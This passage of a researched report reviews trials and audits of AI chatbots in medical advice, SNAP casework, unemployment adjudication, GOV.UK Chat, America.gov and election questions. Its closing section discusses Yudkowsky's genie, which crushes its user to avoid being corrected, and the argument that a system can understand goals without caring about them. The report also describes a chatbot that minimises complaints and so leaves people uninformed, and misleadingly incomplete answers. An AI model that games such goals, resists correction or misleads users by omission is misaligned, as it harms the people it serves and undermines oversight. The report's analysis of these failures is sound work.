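The chatbots rarely did this. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), Amelung, Bean and colleagues had two experts rate 12 of the trial's longer conversations using a method designed to assess medical school applicants. The chatbots were generally polite, but they seldom asked targeted questions or organised the conversation. One participant asked twice how urgent their vomiting was, and both times the chatbot replied that it could not find the information. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the participants were not solely to blame for leaving out information. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and in a clinic the doctor is responsible for asking about them.

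### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether benchmark scores would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with how well participants did when using that model. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of participants using it got the matching scenario right. Exam scores were largely unrelated to participants' results, probably because an exam question already contains the facts a patient might leave out.

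Simulated patients did not behave like real participants, though they seem a more promising substitute because they have to hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real participants. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

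The simulation was a poor guide to which scenarios would cause people trouble, though even an overoptimistic simulation could have shown this. For choosing the level of care, people scored only two to three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher, and the estimates were imprecise. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated patients' scores and people's scores. A developer who used the simulation to decide which conversations to improve would have learned little.

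The trial has limits. Participants were playing a part and had no pain or fear to motivate them. A real patient might try harder, or might panic and explain things less clearly. Real patients also know things about their bodies that a written scenario doesn't include. The ten scenarios covered common conditions, and a chatbot might help more with rare ones that people wouldn't recognise.

All three models are also now several generations out of date, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. The trial is still good evidence that a high score on medical questions doesn't guarantee useful advice, but its percentages probably don't describe current assistants.

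More recent studies are more encouraging, though none repeats the Oxford trial. Google tested a chatbot with 98 patients of a Boston clinic who were about to see a doctor. In more than half of cases, its suggested diagnoses included the one later confirmed, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six conversations, as Live Well News reports in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The patients had real symptoms, which makes the study more realistic than the Oxford trial. But it had no control group, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved care.

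The user's own knowledge also seems to matter. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial of medical students. The 34 students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for the 34 without one. On one rare disease, 85.3 percent of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge whether a suggestion fits those findings, which may be why they gained so much where the public gained nothing. The cases and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

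### Whether newer assistants ask first

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, use the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's vague first complaint and a description that a clinician could act on. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, doctors' diagnoses after reading a referral letter and interviewing the patient matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients.

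Their study had no human participants, but it used much newer models than the Oxford trial. In July 2026, they sent scripted messages to Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and an OpenAI model chosen to resemble ChatGPT. Each of the four scripts opened with a short complaint and included more serious facts later. In one, the patient first wrote that they were throwing up, "maybe food poisoning", and didn't mention a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection until the third message. Together with the vomiting, these details suggest a dangerous complication of diabetes.

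In nine of the 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. Many of these replies also asked questions, but these came at the end of a long message that a sick person might not finish. In the vomiting case, none of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or medication. They did better when the complaint sounded alarming. All three responded to "chest hurt" by listing warning signs and asking questions.

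The researchers then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed before giving any advice. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice too early, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about existing conditions in its first reply.

Because a scripted patient eventually reveals the important facts whatever the model asks, Hua and colleagues ran a stricter test in which another language model played the patient and gave medical information only in answer to questions. They scripted a later message in which the patient revealed the skipped insulin. Before that message, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In a case of calf pain, by contrast, the long car journey that might have caused a blood clot came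 up in all six conversations. The instruction reliably changed the order of the conversation, but it didn't ensure that a model asked the most important question.

The models generally had the medical knowledge they needed. Once patients stated a dangerous plan, such as massaging a leg that might contain a clot, the models corrected it in eight of nine cases even without the instruction. In the ninth, a man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep", and the OpenAI model responded as if he meant water.

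The demonstration was small, with four cases and one run per model and condition. The researchers didn't test how doctors or nurses would reply to the same messages, and the Oxford trial gives good reason to distrust simulated patients. But the demonstration suggests that one of the main problems in that trial persists with newer models. A benefits chatbot could fail in the same way if it explained the general rule on cash gifts first and asked which state the woman lives in at the end of its reply.

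### Caseworkers with a chatbot of known accuracy

The users in the trial by Gosciak and colleagues were professionals, and they did not have to converse with the system to get its answers. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP. They had about four years' experience on average, and each answered 45 multiple-choice questions without using a manual, a search engine or a chatbot of their own.

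The researchers made the questions hard on purpose, basing them on errors that auditors had found in real SNAP cases, and two experts checked each answer. The 31 caseworkers in the control group got 49 percent right, compared with the 20 to 25 percent expected from guessing.

The other 94 caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. Language models had written the suggestions earlier, and the researchers selected right or wrong ones so that each caseworker's chatbot had one of ten levels of accuracy, from 53 to 100 percent. Because the researchers set the accuracy themselves, their results won't go out of date as quickly as those from a test of one model.

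On average, chatbot suggestions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 21 percentage points. Chatbots that were 53 to 73 percent accurate raised it by 8 points, those that were 80 to 93 percent accurate by 24, and those that were 96 to 100 percent accurate by 27. Caseworkers who followed every suggestion from the most accurate group of chatbots would have scored at least 96 percent, but caseworkers using those chatbots averaged 76 percent.

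Some of the shortfall came from under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored 65 percent, compared with 22 percent for the control group, but they still got about a third of the questions wrong despite seeing the right answer. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau".

Caseworkers also followed wrong advice, which is over-reliance. The next table covers the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion. Its last column estimates how accurate a chatbot would have to be before it helped at all. If u is a caseworker's accuracy without a suggestion, r with a right one and w with a wrong one, then a chatbot of accuracy a produces an average accuracy of

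a · r + (1 − a) · w

This is higher than u when a is greater than (u − w) / (r − w).

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion hurt caseworkers over four times as much as a right one helped them. Caseworkers mostly know the answers to these questions already, so a chatbot has to be right more than four-fifths of the time to help more than it hurts. On hard questions, where wrong suggestions could do little harm, even a poor chatbot would help.

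These thresholds are rough, partly because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The researchers also sorted the questions by how well the control group did on them, so luck probably makes the unaided scores look a little too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones. The calculation assumes that caseworkers trust a bad chatbot as much as a good one. That seems about right, because the trial found no significant difference in how often they followed chatbots of different quality, and their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04).

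Caseworkers therefore seem to have both under-relied and over-relied on the suggestions because they couldn't tell good ones from bad. A general warning to be careful would probably make them reject more of both. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word, so that a caseworker can check it. This would help only those who had time to read it, and 37 percent of the participants failed a question testing whether they were paying attention.

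Gosciak and colleagues think that as chatbots improve, caseworkers' failure to use correct advice is a much larger problem than their over-reliance on wrong advice. They are probably right if the goal is average accuracy. But an agency might reasonably worry more about over-reliance, because then the chatbot causes an error that the caseworker would otherwise have avoided.

The trial's conditions were also more favourable to chatbots than real work would be, because SNAP experts picked the most helpful of the correct suggestions and nobody had to write a prompt. Even so, caseworkers took about as long per question with suggestions as without (a median of 37 seconds compared with 38). The real chatbot that inspired the study, built by the company Nava, got 85 percent of the multiple-choice questions right. On a subset of questions that it also had to answer in its own words, its score fell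 from 85 to 76 percent.

### Fourteen weeks of real use

Nava also tried its chatbot in everyday work, in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe the pilot in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (listed by Digital Government Hub as *Helping the Helpers*). They also report that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40 percent, but that figure comes from the same trial of 125 caseworkers, so it is not separate evidence. It appears to express the 21-point gain as a share of the control group's 49 percent.

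In the pilot, about 65 percent of caseworkers with access to the tool used it, and those who did sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over time. It was higher at sites that took an active part in training and where colleagues supported one another, and at sites that handled clients quickly rather than over months.

Even an accurate chatbot can't do much for most clients if caseworkers consult it once a week. Low use could still be sensible if they consulted it mainly for unusual cases, since correct suggestions helped most with hard questions in the trial. The pilot was inconclusive on whether the chatbot made the work less of a burden, partly because few caseworkers answered the final survey.

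The chatbot's answers were also hard to read, averaging a tenth- to twelfth-grade reading level when the recommended level is eighth grade. The policy manuals are harder still and require college-level reading. A caseworker can put the chatbot's answer into simpler words for a client, but the woman with the cash gift would have to work it out alone if she used the chatbot herself.

### Adjudicators with a drafting tool

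Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied adjudicators in Colorado, who decide whether people who have lost or left a job qualify for unemployment benefits. When the worker and the employer give different accounts, or an account is incomplete, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. A poor set of questions can lead to a wrong decision or add another round of letters while the worker waits for money.

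The researchers built a tool that suggests topics to follow up and drafts questions about the ones an adjudicator selects. It used a small version of Llama 3, which they trained further on 46,000 examples based on the work of experienced adjudicators. Claims data could not leave the agency's secure computers, so the researchers could not use the most powerful commercial models. The trial is therefore a weak test of what the best models could do, but it is more realistic because many public bodies face similar restrictions.

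Eight adjudicators alternated between weeks with and without the tool, producing 788 drafts for old claims in which the worker had quit. Comparing each adjudicator's work in the two conditions mattered because adjudicators differ a great deal. Six reviewers, mostly from the agency's quality assurance team, then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

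All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Yet it saved an average of only four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance. The tool wrote quickly, but in complicated cases editing took up the time saved. Adjudicators with the tool asked slightly more questions (4.3 compared with 3.8), but the reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with it.

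The reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the agency's original questions in 54 percent of comparisons, and preferred the original questions in 31 percent. With only 90 comparisons, this difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers also preferred the questions that the trial's adjudicators wrote without the tool to the original ones, by 56 percent to 26. Without this control group, the tool would have looked like a success. The adjudicators may have been better than average, since the agency helped choose them. They also had no backlog to clear, and people often take more care when they know that researchers are watching.

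Magesh and colleagues found little sign of over-reliance or under-reliance. The adjudicators used the tool's draft unchanged 22 percent of the time and discarded it almost entirely only 1 percent of the time. The reviewers judged that the adjudicators' edits improved the drafts. Experienced adjudicators can edit a list of questions well because they can see whether a question is relevant. The caseworkers in Los Angeles, by contrast, had to judge claims about rules that many of them didn't know.

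The tool may help weaker adjudicators more. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their drafts had been worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. This would be valuable, because a worker's benefits shouldn't depend on who handles the claim. But the finding rests on two people whom the researchers grouped by what the two said about the tool, so it needs a trial with new staff. The researchers also didn't measure whether better questions led to faster or more accurate decisions.

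### What better models could change

The trials with numerical scores show how far the combination of person and system can fall short of the system alone.

| Task | People without the system | System alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant medical condition | under 50% | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Choosing the level of medical care | about 43% | 56.3% | under 44.2% |
| Answering SNAP questions, with the most accurate chatbots | 49% | 96–100% | 76.3% |

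In the SNAP trial, caseworkers did not make full use of correct suggestions. More accurate models would reduce the number of wrong suggestions, but most of the gap would remain unless caseworkers had a better way to check the advice. In Colorado, reviewers preferred the adjudicators' own drafts to the tool's unedited ones, so a stronger model might well save time by leaving less to correct.

The Oxford trial is harder to classify. Participants left out symptoms and overlooked correct suggestions, but a better assistant could have asked for the symptoms and given one clear recommendation instead of a list. Developers can train and test both skills. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that assistants still didn't reliably ask the right question in mid-2026, and that instructing them to ask questions first isn't enough.

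Making advice clearer and more convincing can also make caseworkers less likely to catch a chatbot's mistakes. If they followed every suggestion from a chatbot that was 85 percent accurate, they would score 85 percent, well above the 73 percent they averaged with chatbots of roughly that quality. But they would catch none of its mistakes, even on questions they could have answered correctly themselves. An agency that relies on caseworkers to catch a chatbot's errors before they reach the public therefore needs to know how often its own staff spot a wrong answer. It can find out by including some known errors in a test, as Gosciak and colleagues did.

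## Pilots and audits of chatbots that serve the public

When a chatbot answers the public directly, no caseworker can catch its mistakes first, so the public body that runs it has to look for them through pilots with real users and audits with prepared questions.

### How GOV.UK Chat handles a question

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services, from tax to visas. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, began developing it in 2023. A question such as "How can I apply for free childcare?" goes through several stages, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

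A language model first classifies each message and picks one of a fixed set of responses. It returns greetings and sends factual questions to the search stage. The chatbot doesn't give advice, so it tries to direct people who ask for it somewhere useful. If a question is ambiguous, it can ask what the user means. A separate filter blocks inappropriate questions.

The search uses embeddings to find passages that are similar in meaning to the question. The developers split each page into sections but keep the headings attached, so that a paragraph about eligibility doesn't lose the name of the scheme it belongs to. The software then reorders the results by document type. An old press release about childcare might match the parent's words closely, but current guidance should come first.

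Anthropic's model Claude then writes an answer, under instructions to use only the guidance it has received and to cite that guidance. A second filter checks the answer before the parent sees it. If GOV.UK has no complete answer, the chatbot gives a partial one and directs the user to the closest guidance.

A better language model might sort messages more accurately and write clearer answers. But it is allowed to use only what the search finds, so it can't make up for a missing page, even if it learned the rule on that page in pretraining.

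The Government Digital Service decided that its chatbot shouldn't give advice, and that decision has nothing to do with the model's abilities. The parent can find out who qualifies for free childcare, but presumably not whether to take a job that would end the entitlement, although Claude could probably say something sensible about that.

### What "90 percent accurate" means

In the first pilot, 10,136 people used a web version of GOV.UK Chat and asked 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people used it in a test version of the GOV.UK app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest measurement to 90 percent in the latest.

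Subject experts and automated tools judge the answers. They count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for content published on GOV.UK, so an answer that is true but covers only part of the question fails. Many of the failures were true but incomplete answers, though the published results don't separate them from false ones.

The chatbot also doesn't answer every question. In the first pilot, some users got no answer because they phrased questions in ways it couldn't answer with confidence. The developers then added clarifying questions, and the chatbot now answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent refers to those answers, about 79 percent of in-scope questions get a fully accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), 9 percent get a wrong or incomplete one, and 12 percent get none.

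The cause of the improvement in accuracy is hard to identify because the developers changed the language model, the search and the instructions between the early prototype and the app version, and the users changed too. The Government Digital Service credits both its own data scientists and better models. It assessed its own chatbot, with help from other departments, and reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but it gives no figures for those assistants.

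The evidence on what users thought is weaker. In a survey after the app pilot, 73 percent found the chatbot useful and 64 percent were satisfied. These figures appear to rest on only 45 responses, so the 73 percent figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. In 2023, nearly 70 percent of users had called the prototype useful. The groups aren't comparable enough to draw firm conclusions, but the small difference suggests that users' ratings may be a poor way to detect errors, since a clear but wrong answer can still seem useful to the person who receives it.

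Users also want faster answers. The chatbot took 10.7 seconds on average to reply, and satisfaction rose when the researchers simulated quicker replies. The newest models were more accurate but slower, and the developers chose accuracy. An agency that judged its chatbot mainly by satisfaction might have chosen speed.

The chatbot became available in the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity. Before the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that the chatbot performed at the same level as in the recent pilot.

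The government hopes the chatbot will reduce demand on its phone lines. Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that some call centres receive around 100,000 calls a day, and that officials think the chatbot could handle up to half of them. If it handled 50,000 questions a day as well as it apparently did in the pilot, about 4,400 people a day would get a wrong or incomplete answer. That might still be an improvement, depending on how often call-centre staff make mistakes and how many callers give up before anyone answers.

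### When a partial answer is worse than none

The Government Digital Service prefers a partial answer with its limits stated, or no answer, to a misleading one. Stating the limits matters because someone who gets most of an answer, and isn't told that it is incomplete, has a reason to stop looking, while someone who gets no answer knows that she still has to find out.

In Utah, for example, voters who return a ballot by mail are supposed to write four digits from an identity document on it. If they forget, officials can still count the ballot by checking the signature. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots about this rule in English and Spanish. When the question was specifically about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only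 four of those explained the signature check. A voter who had posted her ballot without the digits and then read one of the other five could easily believe that she had lost her vote.

The chatbots evidently had access to the exception, since they usually gave it when asked, but they left it out when the voter didn't know enough to ask. People dealing with an agency often don't know enough to ask either. If the woman with the cash gift were told only that money from relatives counts as income, she might turn down her brother's offer to pay her landlord, or report a loan as a gift.

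Whether a partial answer does more harm than a refusal depends on what share of the people who ask are affected by the missing exception, and how much it costs them. Suppose it affects one in ten and costs each of them $200 in lost benefits, for an average of $20 per person who asks. If a refusal costs everyone $10 worth of time on the phone, and they all then get the right answer, refusing is better. If the exception affects only one in a hundred, the partial answer costs $2 on average, so it is better than refusing. Adding a sentence to the partial answer, such as "Loans and rent paid straight to your landlord are different", would be better still.

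The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested 11 language models in early 2026 on more than 22,000 questions based on GOV.UK content. The models rarely declined to answer, even when their answers were incomplete or wrong. This makes it look less like a weakness that GOV.UK Chat left 12 percent of questions unanswered, though some of the people who asked them probably went on to ask a general-purpose chatbot that answered anyway.

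### Election questions in English and Spanish

De la Fuente and colleagues work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. In June 2026, they wrote 20 questions for each of ten US states. Fifteen of each state's questions were ordinary ones about voting, and five were built around false or misleading claims. They asked each question in English and Spanish to six chatbots that could search the web, for a total of 2,400 answers.

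For the ordinary questions, the researchers first compiled complete answers from official sources. A language model flagged possible errors in the chatbots' replies, and seven analysts then classified them. An answer counted as incomplete if its main point was correct but a voter who followed it might still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

In English, 71 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent in Spanish. Outdated or false answers made up 12 percent of the total in English and 18 percent in Spanish, so most of the 16-point gap came from answers that left out information.

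| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

De la Fuente and colleagues think better models won't close this gap unless developers make it a priority, because the models mostly have the knowledge but leave it out of their answers. The table partly supports this, since Gemini was nearly as good as GPT-5.5 in English but lost about three times as many points in Spanish. However, GPT-5.5 lost only seven points, so a small gap was already possible in mid-2026.

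The errors had at least two causes. For the 2026 elections, Arizona gives voters whose signatures officials can't verify five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. The most likely explanation for such a widely shared mistake is that the current rule is hard to find online, so a clearer official page might help more than a better model. In Ohio, by contrast, the best model was right 83 percent of the time and the worst 30 percent. All the models had access to the same official information, so the weaker ones apparently failed to find or apply it.

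The chatbots did much better on the questions with false claims, rejecting the claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones. Journalists have checked many of these claims at length. Far fewer people have written about what happens to an Ohio voter who moves and misses the deadline to update her address. Most questions to a benefits agency are more like that voter's question than like the ones with false claims.

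The researchers chose states with recent or disputed changes to their election rules, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developers' software instead of the apps that voters use, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

A later study found a similar error rate with different questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a test of seven chatbots conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

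Each question in the election audit stood alone, so a chatbot gained nothing by asking for missing facts. In the terms of Vals AI's Public Benefits Bench, a better web search might have found Arizona's new deadline, but a chatbot could learn which state the woman with the cash gift lives in only through conversation.

### America.gov and the operator's instructions

On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot for questions about the US government. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and bases its answers on official government sources. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, noted that America.gov was not yet connected to federal agencies' services. On the same day, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House launches AI-powered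 ‘America.gov’ digital front door*.

When users asked about the 2020 election on the first day, the chatbot replied that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result, which contradicts President Trump. On the second day, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever.

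The change was not uniform. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer Lotz on the morning of 30 September, while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was answering Lotz again. Rewording a question also sometimes changed the response.

There are several possible explanations. The people who run the site may have changed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Or the questions may have been close to the limit of what the existing instructions allowed, so that whether the chatbot refused was a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also have responded differently to the instructions, and the site reuses some answers for up to two hours. Legum's article calls the change censorship. New instructions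 are plausible, since several news organisations got answers on the first day and refusals appeared only on the second. But the return of the answers a few hours later fits the other explanations at least as well, and the White House said only that the site would continue to be updated.

A system can understand a question, have the answer in its sources and still not give it. Whatever caused the change in the chatbot's replies, the models hadn't suddenly lost the information about who won the 2020 election. Someone who tested only the replies from 30 September might have concluded that the chatbot couldn't read election records.

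An auditor can often tell these cases apart by asking the underlying model the same question outside the government's service. If the model answers correctly there but refuses on America.gov, the cause is probably how the operator set up the site. If it fails in both places, the cause is more likely to be the model or the developer's restrictions. The auditor should repeat the questions over several days and from different locations, because a single refusal could be due to chance.

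Operators have good reasons to restrict some answers. Many people would prefer a benefits chatbot to stay out of party politics, for example. The Government Digital Service bans GOV.UK Chat from giving advice, but it states the ban publicly, so people can object to it. The agency responsible for America.gov did not immediately respond when Axios, Lotz's publication, asked about the chatbot's rules, and the chatbot refused to reveal its instructions. If an agency told its chatbot never to mention that rent paid straight to a landlord doesn't count as income, the woman with the cash gift would have no way of knowing about that instruction.

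An operator can also influence a chatbot's answers by choosing its sources. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) points out that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has said that AI could free patients from "medical tyranny". Official sources are usually the right ones for a question about benefits. But a chatbot that follows them faithfully will repeat their mistakes, and if an agency rewrites a page for political reasons, the chatbot's answer will change too.

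These questions will matter more with the site's next version, planned for early 2027, which is supposed to let people fill in forms and apply for services. An omission could then end up in an application, where the user may not see it.

### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health underrated

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York collected 960 responses from it by testing 60 medical cases in 16 versions each, varying details such as the patient's sex and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52 percent of emergencies. For example, it did not send a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to the emergency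 department. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said it was right about textbook emergencies.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company keeps updating the model. The first point is fair, because a real user could answer follow-up questions, which isn't possible with a written case. But it is unclear whether real use would give better results, because chatbots in the Oxford trial did worse in conversation with people than when they received the whole case at once.

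The 52 percent figure also depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers included, and would have been lower with more textbook cases. The study is better evidence that the chatbot has a dangerous weakness than of how many of its users are in danger.

A chatbot can underrate an emergency even if it understands the medicine. Deciding how urgently to act also requires a judgement about which mistake is worse. Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency, H the harm of missing it and C the cost of an unnecessary trip to hospital. Sending the patient is the better choice when

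p · H > (1 − p) · C

If missing an emergency is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the emergency room, a chatbot should send anyone whose probability of an emergency is above about 1 percent. If it weighs the two mistakes equally, it will send only those above 50 percent. Two chatbots with the same medical knowledge could give the same patient opposite advice, and a test of medical facts would not reveal the difference. Training on human feedback might wrongly raise the threshold if raters prefer reassuring answers.

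### Oversight that loosens in stages

Some public bodies are letting AI systems make decisions as well as answer questions. In October 2026, a pilot approved by the state of Utah began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes how physicians supervise the pilot. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

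This is a sensible way to introduce a system whose error rate is unknown, but it works much better for common errors than for rare ones. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 100. There is about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it will make none with the first 100 patients, so a clean record at that stage is weak evidence of safety. By 500 patients, that chance falls below 1 percent. But if the rate is one patient in 1,000, there is a 61 percent chance that all 500 reviews will find no serious mistake. That may be acceptable for mild creams, but an agency would want many more reviews before it relaxed its checks on decisions to end a family's food assistance.

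The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every mistake. The Los Angeles caseworkers often accepted wrong suggestions about SNAP, and a physician who has approved 90 good prescriptions in a row may not read the next one closely. An agency could use the same staged approach for its chatbot, with staff approving the first few hundred replies. It would learn more from the later samples by picking unusual cases, because a random sample will be mostly easy questions.

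### The limits of pilots and audits

The GOV.UK pilots assessed the chatbot's answers and asked users for their opinions. Users reported that it saved them time and helped them decide what to do, but the researchers didn't find out whether more parents received the childcare support they were entitled to. Comparing people who use the chatbot with people who phone could be misleading, because the chatbot users may be more confident with technology. The Government Digital Service plans to test the chatbot on the GOV.UK website. If the agency initially offered the chatbot to a randomly chosen half of visitors, it could compare how many people in each half completed an application.

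Pilots also miss people who never use the service. The app pilot relied on Apple's system for testing apps, so Android users couldn't take part. The public version requires a smartphone and the GOV.UK app, which had 563,000 registered users in May 2026, a small fraction of the British population. When a reader of the launch announcement asked what people without a smartphone should do, the Government Digital Service answered that the website remains available and that it plans to explore a web version of the chatbot. People who struggle to read the website may need a conversational service most, and some of them don't have a smartphone.

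Many errors go unnoticed. If a chatbot tells the woman with the cash gift that she needn't report the money, she has no reason to complain until the agency asks for repayment, perhaps a year later. By then, she may no longer have a record of the conversation. Someone wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may never find out. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of accuracy. The Government Digital Service's count of 508 attempts to trick its chatbot into harmful answers, all unsuccessful, has the same weakness, because it would leave out any attempt that nobody recognised.

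Checking a large enough random sample of live answers would find some of these errors. The British Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise asylum cases for its staff. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), an investigation by a campaign group, reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. It also reports that spot checks of the tool in use found higher error rates than the pilot had.

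## Whether systems that model human values act on them

On its second day, the America.gov chatbot refused to answer a question it had answered the day before. A language model can similarly fail to act on what it has learned about values. For example, it might reassure the woman with the cash gift when it could have predicted that she would want the truth.

A system represents a person's values if it contains usable information about them. It is guided by those values if the information affects what it does, even when something else, such as a reward for pleasing her, favors acting differently. This difference doesn't depend on whether machines have feelings. A good con artist, for example, accurately understands his victims' hopes and fears but uses that understanding against them.

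### The genie that understands the wish

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote about this problem before language models could hold a conversation. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the building's centre. The machine could do this by hurling her out of the building, because the user forgot to ask for her to be alive and unhurt.

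The machine also has a button for users who regret a wish, and it avoids outcomes in which anyone presses it. So a burning beam crushes the user before he can reach the button. An agency that told a chatbot to minimise complaints could get a milder version of this result, because people who never learn they missed out on benefits don't complain.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant but might not act on it. Its programmers have to give it goals before it is clever enough to interpret them. If they make a mistake, the machine will eventually work out what they meant but have no reason to act on it, because doing what they meant was never its goal. An instruction to "do what I mean" doesn't solve the problem, because somebody first has to turn it into code. Soares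 similarly warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a machine will act as its programmers specified, and that the specification may fit their intentions poorly.

Language models have changed the order of events that Bensinger assumed. An assistant learns language in pretraining, before its developers train it to behave in a particular way, so they can give it instructions in English that it can already interpret. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good at language so early. But his main point, that a system can understand a goal without having it, does not depend on the order.

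### What GPT-4 was evidence of

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguished specifying human values from understanding them and caring about them. Specifying them means producing a function that openly shows people how good any outcome is. He argued that GPT-4 had come close to this, because it gave reasonable answers to moral questions about as reliably as an ordinary person and usually did what users intended instead of what they literally said.

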